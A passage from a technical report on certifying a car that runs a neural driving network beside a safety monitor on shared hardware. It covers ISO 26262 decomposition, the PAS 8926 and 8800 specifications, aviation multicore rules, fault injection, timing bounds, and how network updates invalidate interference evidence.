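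A large network cannot currently meet that level by conventional means. Its developers would have to specify how each software unit should behave, review the unit against that specification and test it systematically, but billions of learned weights do not divide into units with specifications. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* distinguishes "Mixed ASIL Design" from "Maximum ASIL Design", in which all the software meets the highest level. Only the mixed design is practical for a car with a large driving network.

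The other permitted ways of splitting the requirement, C(D) with A(D) or B(D) with B(D), do not help because they also need independence and would give the network at least ASIL A. Running two copies of the network and comparing their outputs does not help either. According to the first edition, identical copies generally do not justify a lower ASIL, because they contain the same design errors.

The carmaker therefore has to fix the row that failed. It can remove the shared resource, for example by moving the monitor to a separate microcontroller, or develop that resource to ASIL D, which is feasible for a small hypervisor but hardly for Linux. It can also ensure that the common cause leads to a safe state. In its note on identical copies, ISO accepts evidence of such a safe state as an alternative to evidence of independence. The same reasoning supports using a brake controller that stops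 the car when the whole chip goes silent.

A shared cause may invalidate the decomposition of only one requirement, since engineers have to decompose each requirement separately. If the shared vehicle width undermines the decomposition of the requirement to keep clear of obstacles, a requirement that doesn't use the width can keep its own. A shared power supply, however, affects all the requirements.

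### What PAS 8926 and PAS 8800 add

ISO has published two publicly available specifications (PAS) for software that the 2018 standard was not written to cover. ISO can issue a PAS faster than a full standard.

ISO/PAS 8926 concerns existing software whose developers did not follow ISO 26262, such as Linux or a commercial library. The August 2023 draft classifies this software by the uncertainty of its development history, which makes hidden design errors more likely, and by its complexity, which makes them harder to find. Simple software with a well-known history can go through ISO 26262's existing qualification procedure. More doubtful software needs further evaluation of its suitability and additional verification in the design that will use it.

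The draft lists an operating system that keeps programs apart as an example of software with safety-related properties. If the network and the monitor ran in one Linux system, Linux would have to provide the freedom from interference. The carmaker must also show that unused functions cannot interfere with safety, and that unintended behaviour is absent or carries a sufficiently low risk. This is a great deal of work for an operating system with tens of millions of lines of code. ISO lets each organisation set a complexity limit, and does not recommend using software above that limit in this way.

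If Linux runs only the network, behind an ASIL D hypervisor, Linux errors cannot reach the monitor through memory, and the carmaker has much less to show about Linux itself. PAS 8926 is therefore more useful for components that the monitor depends on than for the network's own software. It also offers no way to raise the network to ASIL D. The draft defines complexity as how difficult software is to understand and verify, and large neural networks are among the hardest programs to understand.

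ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It describes how to derive safety requirements for a learned component, manage its training and test data, and argue that its remaining errors are acceptable. This can help a carmaker reduce r, the rate at which the network needs stopping, and support claims about errors that the monitor cannot catch, such as running a red light. It does not replace the analysis of what the two programs share, because a network with an excellent PAS 8800 argument can still fill the memory queues.

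### The third edition

In 2024, Ward identified the open problems for the next edition of ISO 26262. ISO wrote the standard for separate systems such as braking and steering, each an "item" with a clear boundary. On a central computer that runs many vehicle functions, engineers first have to decide what the item is and then how to demonstrate freedom from interference inside it. Ward also asked how ISO would combine the new specifications with the main standard.

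ISO's working group on functional safety began revising Part 9 in October 2024. Comments on the second working draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2026), closed on 3 March 2026. The draft's scope still lists decomposition, coexistence, dependent failures and safety analyses, so the basic structure seems likely to survive. ISO has also changed the working title of Part 3 from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level".

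ISO has since opened twelve-week ballots on the drafts of two other parts. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) covers supporting processes such as change management and software qualification, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026) is the general guideline. Both ballots opened on 14 October 2026 and end in early January 2027. ISO published the parts of the 2018 edition together, so Part 9 has probably reached a similar stage, and Ward's forecast of publication in late 2027 still looks realistic.

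The drafts of Parts 8 and 10 of the third edition exempt systems whose development began before its publication, as the 2018 edition did. A carmaker that starts work today can therefore finish its analysis under the 2018 edition. The exemption does not automatically cover later alterations, and the carmaker has to adapt its safety activities to each change. Driving networks change often, so a car developed under the 2018 edition may well come under the third through a software update.

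## Testing for interference, and when the evidence expires

In the sample analysis, the entry for execution time was sufficient only if tests on the actual chip confirmed the memory latency and the watchdog's reaction. ISO 26262 leaves the carmaker to plan much of this testing. Aviation regulators give more explicit instructions, because aircraft makers also put critical software on processors whose cores share memory.

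### The aviation rules for multicore processors

The rules began as CAST-32A, a 2016 position paper. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, based its *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) on that paper, and the US regulator, the FAA, followed with its own *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems for aircraft, describes the two documents as substantially identical. An aircraft maker may use another method if it is equally safe and the agency approves it.

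EASA defines an interference channel as "a platform property that may cause interference between software applications or tasks". No program has to fail first, so the definition clearly covers Haworth's case of a program that works correctly and still delays another. For software at the two strictest levels, the developer has to:

1. Identify the interference channels that could affect the software, and verify the remedy chosen for each.
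2. Allocate the processor's resources and verify that total demand stays within them, even in the worst case.
3. Verify that every program works and finishes in time while everything runs in the "intended final configuration", with the final settings and all the software installed.
4. Identify the effects of failures inside the processor and contain them, possibly with a "safety net" outside it.

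Developers may test programs separately if the platform has robust partitioning. This means, among other things, that no program can use more than its allotted execution time, whatever the other cores are doing. Without robust partitioning, they may test a program separately only if they have dealt with the interference that affects it. EASA considers simulation less likely to find errors than tests on the real processor, because interference arises in proprietary mechanisms inside the chip.

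The rules are less clear about GPUs. They exempt cores connected only by conventional data buses, without shared memory or cache, and include graphics processors controlled by another core in this category. A GPU that shares DRAM with the monitor does not meet the condition, so the exemption does not cover every GPU. EASA's planning objective also covers contention from hardware as well as software.

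*On the Reliability of Hardware Event Monitors in MPSoCs for Critical Domains* (Barrera, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the automotive standard ISO 26262, which requires evidence of freedom from interference, with the aviation guidance CAST-32A, which explicitly calls for developers to identify interference channels and bound their effects. The timing faults in Annex D of ISO 26262 include deadlock, livelock and faulty synchronisation, but not slow memory. A carmaker can therefore borrow the aviation steps for the timing part of its dependent failure analysis, but it still has to analyse common causes of failure such as a shared power supply.

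### Checking code and design models

Static analysis examines code without running it. For the monitor in the running example, a tool would list every variable, memory region and function that the monitor uses, and flag those that the network's software can also reach. The tool should flag only the message buffer and the calls to the hypervisor. If it also flags a shared logging service, that service could block the monitor, which might wait when the log's queue is full.

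A clean list is good evidence that the analysed code has no unintended connections, but it can't reveal a misdirected copy by the GPU or a long wait for DRAM, because neither appears in the monitor's code. The tool needs all the code that the monitor calls, but not the network's millions of lines, because the hypervisor has to confine the network whatever its code does.

A deadlock depends on the order of events, and a test may never produce the order that causes it. *Automated Freedom from Interference Analysis for Automotive Software* (Leitner-Fischer, Leue and Liu, 2016), from the University of Konstanz and the supplier ZF TRW, uses model checking, which explores every state that a model of the design can reach. The paper treats a causal chain as a sign of interference if an event in a lower-ASIL component precedes one in a higher-ASIL component.

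Their example was an airbag controller with two redundant decision paths, both of which must give the signal to deploy. They deliberately added a deadlock in which each path waits for the other. The deadlock could prevent deployment in a crash, but it could not trigger the airbag by mistake. After they added a watchdog that resets both paths, the tool took about a minute to find a sequence from deadlock through reset to deployment.

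Leitner-Fischer and colleagues conclude that the watchdog ensures deployment but, strictly, the sequence shows that the airbag can still deploy, not that it always does so in time. Any such result also applies only to the model, so if the model of a network and its monitor leaves out the memory controller, the tool can't find a deadline missed because of slow memory.

### Injecting faults

ISO 26262 also calls for fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt hardware or software to see whether the safety mechanisms work. Cinque, De Simone and Marchetta (2022) did this to the Jailhouse hypervisor in *Certify the Uncertified*, using a two-core board with Linux on one core and a small real-time system on the other. In one set of one-minute tests, they flipped a random bit in a processor register once every 100 calls to the hypervisor's exception handler.

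The real-time system kept working in most of these tests, but the whole board crashed in 30% of them. In a few, the real-time system stopped and Linux was unaffected. Under heavier injection, Jailhouse sometimes listed the real-time system as running when the system was doing nothing, so a car that relied on this status would drive without a monitor.

Real bit flips are far rarer than those in the tests, so the 30% is not a failure rate for a car. The faults were also in the hypervisor itself, so the tests measure how much both systems depend on it, not how well it keeps a fault in one from affecting the other. To test containment, engineers would inject stray writes, misdirected copies and driver hangs on the network's side and check that the monitor never misses a deadline.

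Each passed test shows that a barrier works against the injected fault. Estimating the probability of failure takes far more tests. If none of n representative trials fails, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Under the earlier hazard calculation, the monitor could be missing in at most one in a million network failures, so engineers would need three million injections without losing the monitor. At a minute each, that takes nearly six years on one board or three weeks on a hundred. The result would still depend on how closely the injected faults resemble real ones.

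### Running stress programs beside the monitor

For timing, engineers run the monitor beside programs designed to slow it down. Costa and colleagues built SP-IMPact to automate such tests on partitioned systems. On a chip with four Arm cores, one virtual machine ran automotive benchmarks under Linux while another used three cores to read or write continuously. With six buffer sizes, two kinds of access and seven ways of dividing the cache, there were

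6 × 2 × 7 = 84

set-ups. One image-processing benchmark took 4.37 ms alone and 9.83 ms while the other machine wrote to a 1 MiB buffer. Reserving half of the cache's colours for the benchmark reduced the slowdown from 2.25 to 1.80 times.

They left out bandwidth limits because these would have multiplied the number of set-ups. Testing five budgets and four periods for just one of the machines would raise the number from 84 to 1,680. The published tests also concentrate on the cache and the bus, so they provide little evidence about the IOMMU or the interrupt controller.

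If the monitor passes, it can tolerate those stress programs at those settings. Another access pattern may interfere more, even with less traffic, as happened in Sullivan and colleagues' tests.

In *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026) choose their tests more systematically, using PHYLOG, a method developed for aircraft certification. Engineers first model the parts of the chip that start, carry or serve memory requests. They then calculate which requests can interfere and confirm the predictions with small benchmarks.

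Their model of the Raspberry Pi 4 showed that interference can occur through each core's private cache, a channel that is easy to overlook. On this chip, data in a private cache must also be in the shared cache, so when another core evicts it from the shared cache, the private copy disappears too. A monitor small enough to fit in its core's private cache is therefore less protected than it seems. The model shows where interference is possible but not how long the delay would be, and it can't predict interference through a part that the engineers left out.

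### Counters and measurements that mislead

Hardware counters can help explain a delay, for instance by counting cache misses. Barrera and colleagues checked counters on NVIDIA's Xavier and TX2 chips and on a Zynq UltraScale+, using programs simple enough for an expert to work out the correct counts. Some counters matched, but others disagreed with the official documentation. Chipmakers mainly intended the counters for debugging and verified them less strictly than safety hardware.

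This affects protection as well as testing, because many software regulators rely on the same counters. If a counter registers only two of every three memory accesses, a budget of 1 GB/s allows 1.5 GB/s of actual traffic.

Engineers also cannot measure every hardware event in a single run. Vilardell, Serra and colleagues (2020), in *HRM*, note that chips can track hundreds of events but usually have only four to eight counters to record them. At eight events per run, measuring all 273 available on Xavier would take 35 runs, each with slightly different interference.

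Reading the counters can disturb the program under test. Jafri, Rahman and colleagues (2026) report in *A Centralized Performance Monitoring Architecture for Heterogeneous Multicore SoCs* that the standard Linux tool takes periodic readings at most once per millisecond, so a 3 ms check gets about three. They propose a separate hardware unit that collects events from the whole chip, and they have built a prototype on a reconfigurable chip. Carmakers can't add such a unit to a finished SoC.

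Even a simple time measurement can be wrong. In *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*, Swami and Chougule (2026) timed an image classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano with both software and an external instrument. The software logged the duration of each run, and the instrument recorded a pin that went high at the start and low at the end. They marked the beginning of each recording with a long pulse so they could match the two records in order.

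The classifier took about 80 to 250 ms when it ran on the processor cores, and the marker lasted 200 ms. The analysis program misidentified slow runs as markers and paired the wrong data without reporting an error. The summary statistics looked plausible. Swami and Chougule fixed the problem by lengthening the marker to 1,000 ms.

They found another discrepancy while a stress program was writing to storage. In each of three tests, the software log showed all 100 runs and no sign of a problem, but the external instrument recorded 2, 122 and 0 of the 200 expected signal changes. Three tests were too few to estimate how often this happens, and in the last one the fault may have been in the recording computer.

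A test of the monitor could fail in the same way. If engineers match checks to network loads by their order, they will match every check after a lost pulse to the wrong load, and a late check may appear to have happened while the network was idle. It would be safer for the monitor to output a sequence number with each check, so that a lost pulse leaves a visible gap.

### Bounds on execution time

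Tests measure only some of the possible delays, whereas worst-case execution time analysis is meant to find an upper limit on them. A tool finds the longest path through the program and adds up the longest possible time for each step. For the monitor, those times include the longest wait for memory.

Pedroni (2026), in *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures*, proves such a limit for a deliberately simple chip. Each of N cores can have only one unfinished memory request, and the memory serves one request at a time, taking L for each. In the worst case, a request waits for one from every other core, or

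(N − 1) × L.

In the running example, the monitor makes about 12,000 DRAM accesses of 100 ns per check. On a four-core chip of this kind, interference adds at most 12,000 × 3 × 100 ns = 3.6 ms, so the check takes up to 6.6 ms. Engineers would also have to allow for data that the monitor normally finds in the shared cache, including the time to reload it after an eviction.

The proof assumes a single memory bank, a cache that handles one miss at a time, and no DMA or power management. These assumptions don't hold for a GPU. If 1,000 GPU requests could be ahead of each monitor request, the same reasoning gives a delay of 1.2 seconds. Pedroni, who founded a chip company, intends the result for processors designed to be predictable and provides no measurements.

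### Hardware without documentation

The rule a chip uses to choose the next memory request is often secret. Pedroni's proof avoids this problem by assuming that the monitor's request always comes last. This assumption is safe but pessimistic, and engineers still need to know how many requests can be ahead of the monitor's.

Khelassi and colleagues modelled the Raspberry Pi's GPU as a single component, partly because they lacked documentation. This was reasonable for their test program, which ran on the processor cores, but in a car most of the neural network's traffic would come from the GPU.

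The software that controls the GPU is also partly closed-source. In *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) explain that most of the logic behind CUDA is in a proprietary part of the driver, which sends work to the GPU without going through the operating system's kernel. They modified the open part of the driver to pause each submission and read its commands. They found that the driver chooses how to copy data based on the size of the transfer, and that newer CUDA releases launch the same work with fewer commands. A driver update can therefore change the timing of the GPU's work even if the network stays the same.

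Interference is also hard to detect when the monitor uses the GPU. *Unleashing the Power of Preemptive Priority-based Scheduling for Real-Time GPU Tasks* (2024) points out that profilers such as NVIDIA's Nsight Systems do not report when the GPU switches between programs. If a safety kernel spends 4 ms waiting for its turn, the profiler shows it as a kernel that took 4 ms longer to run.

Engineers can avoid some of this uncertainty by capping the GPU's traffic with a limiter outside the GPU and assuming that the GPU may send anything within the cap. They then have to understand the limiter rather than the whole GPU and its driver.

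### What a vendor's certificate covers

In January 2025, NVIDIA announced that DriveOS 6.0 conforms to ASIL D, "pending certification release". The assessor, TÜV SÜD, said this was "pending final certification activities" in a statement that NVIDIA published. TÜV SÜD had already certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process, but under a different standard. Thor runs DriveOS 7, so a carmaker using Thor needs the certificate and safety manual for that version.

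TÜV SÜD has also assessed the Orin chip, as a safety element out of context. According to the forum announcement *DRIVE Orin achieves safety certification for ISO26262*, the chip meets ASIL D for systematic failures and ASIL B for random ones.

Such assessments are valuable because a carmaker can't easily inspect how NVIDIA developed its chip and operating system. But an assessor who has not seen the carmaker's network and monitor cannot confirm that the monitor meets its deadline. The carmaker still has to:

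- configure the partitions and confirm the vendor's assumptions of use;
- find a limit for the monitor's delay on the finished system;
- meet the ASIL D requirements for random failures, for instance with a separate microcontroller;
- show that the watchdog stops the car in time.

An ASIL D operating system also doesn't necessarily have robust partitioning in EASA's sense. The announcements give no upper limit on how long one program can delay another through shared memory, so they don't justify testing the monitor on its own.

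### What a network update invalidates

Each update of the network changes the final configuration, and even a different layer size can affect interference. Khelassi and colleagues multiplied matrices of various shapes and found that enlarging the dimension the two matrices have in common caused far more accesses to the shared cache than enlarging either of the others. Language models often use matrices with such uneven dimensions.

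When EASA was drafting its rules, the UK CAA (2020), Britain's aviation regulator, suggested a note on later modifications. It would have required the developer to show that the robust partitioning was still intact or to run the tests on the real processor that it had originally been allowed to skip. EASA's published objective has no such note, but a car developer faces the same choice after a modification.

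Suppose that the carmaker tests the monitor only beside release 1 of the network. Memory latency rises 2.25-fold, and the check takes 4.5 ms. Release 2 has larger layers and longer inputs. Latency now rises fourfold, and evictions double the monitor's DRAM accesses, so the check takes

1.8 ms + 4 × 2.4 ms = 11.4 ms,

and misses its 10 ms deadline. The monitor, hypervisor and chip are unchanged, and the first measurement was correct, but it no longer describes the car.

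Now suppose that hardware limits the GPU to 150 GB/s and reserves part of the cache for the monitor. The engineers test the monitor beside stress programs that use the whole 150 GB/s in several patterns, instead of relying on release 1. The worst pattern triples memory latency, so the check takes 1.8 + 3 × 1.2 = 5.4 ms.

Release 1 reads 6 GB for each path, which takes at least 40 ms at the limit. Release 2 reads 9 GB, which takes at least 60 ms. The limit still holds, so the extra traffic delays the network instead of the monitor. Each path arrives 20 ms later, during which a car at 90 km/h travels half a metre. The engineers have to test whether the network still drives well with that delay, but the extra traffic alone is no reason to repeat the monitor's timing test.

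If release 2 changes its memory access pattern and sends many requests to a single bank, it could raise latency more than threefold while staying far below 150 GB/s. The watchdog would still stop the car if a check were late, so the car would still be protected against a collision after the update, but it might stop unnecessarily.

| Evidence from release 1 | After release 2 |
|---|---|
| Check time beside the old network | No longer applies |
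| Check time beside stress programs at the enforced limit | Applies to the tested patterns |
| Tests of the hypervisor's tables and the IOMMU | Apply if the memory layout and settings are unchanged |
| Watchdog reaction time | Applies if the watchdog and brakes are unchanged |
| Rate of unnecessary stops | Needs new measurements |
| Rate at which the network needs stopping | Needs new measurements |

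A carmaker could instead repeat every test automatically for each release. This is worth doing and is the only way to update the last two rows. But a few nights of testing give only limited evidence about the monitor's deadline, because they sample a small part of the traffic that the new network can produce and may miss the rare crowded street where the load is highest.

Evidence based on a limit can also expire even if the network stays the same. New firmware may change the map of memory banks, or a new version of the monitor may read more data. If the monitor's waiting time without interference grows from 1.2 to 2.8 ms, a threefold rise in latency makes the check take 10.2 ms, which is too late. Engineers should therefore record the versions and settings on which each result depends. At start-up, the monitor can compare the hardware limits with the tested values and keep the network from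 driving if they differ.
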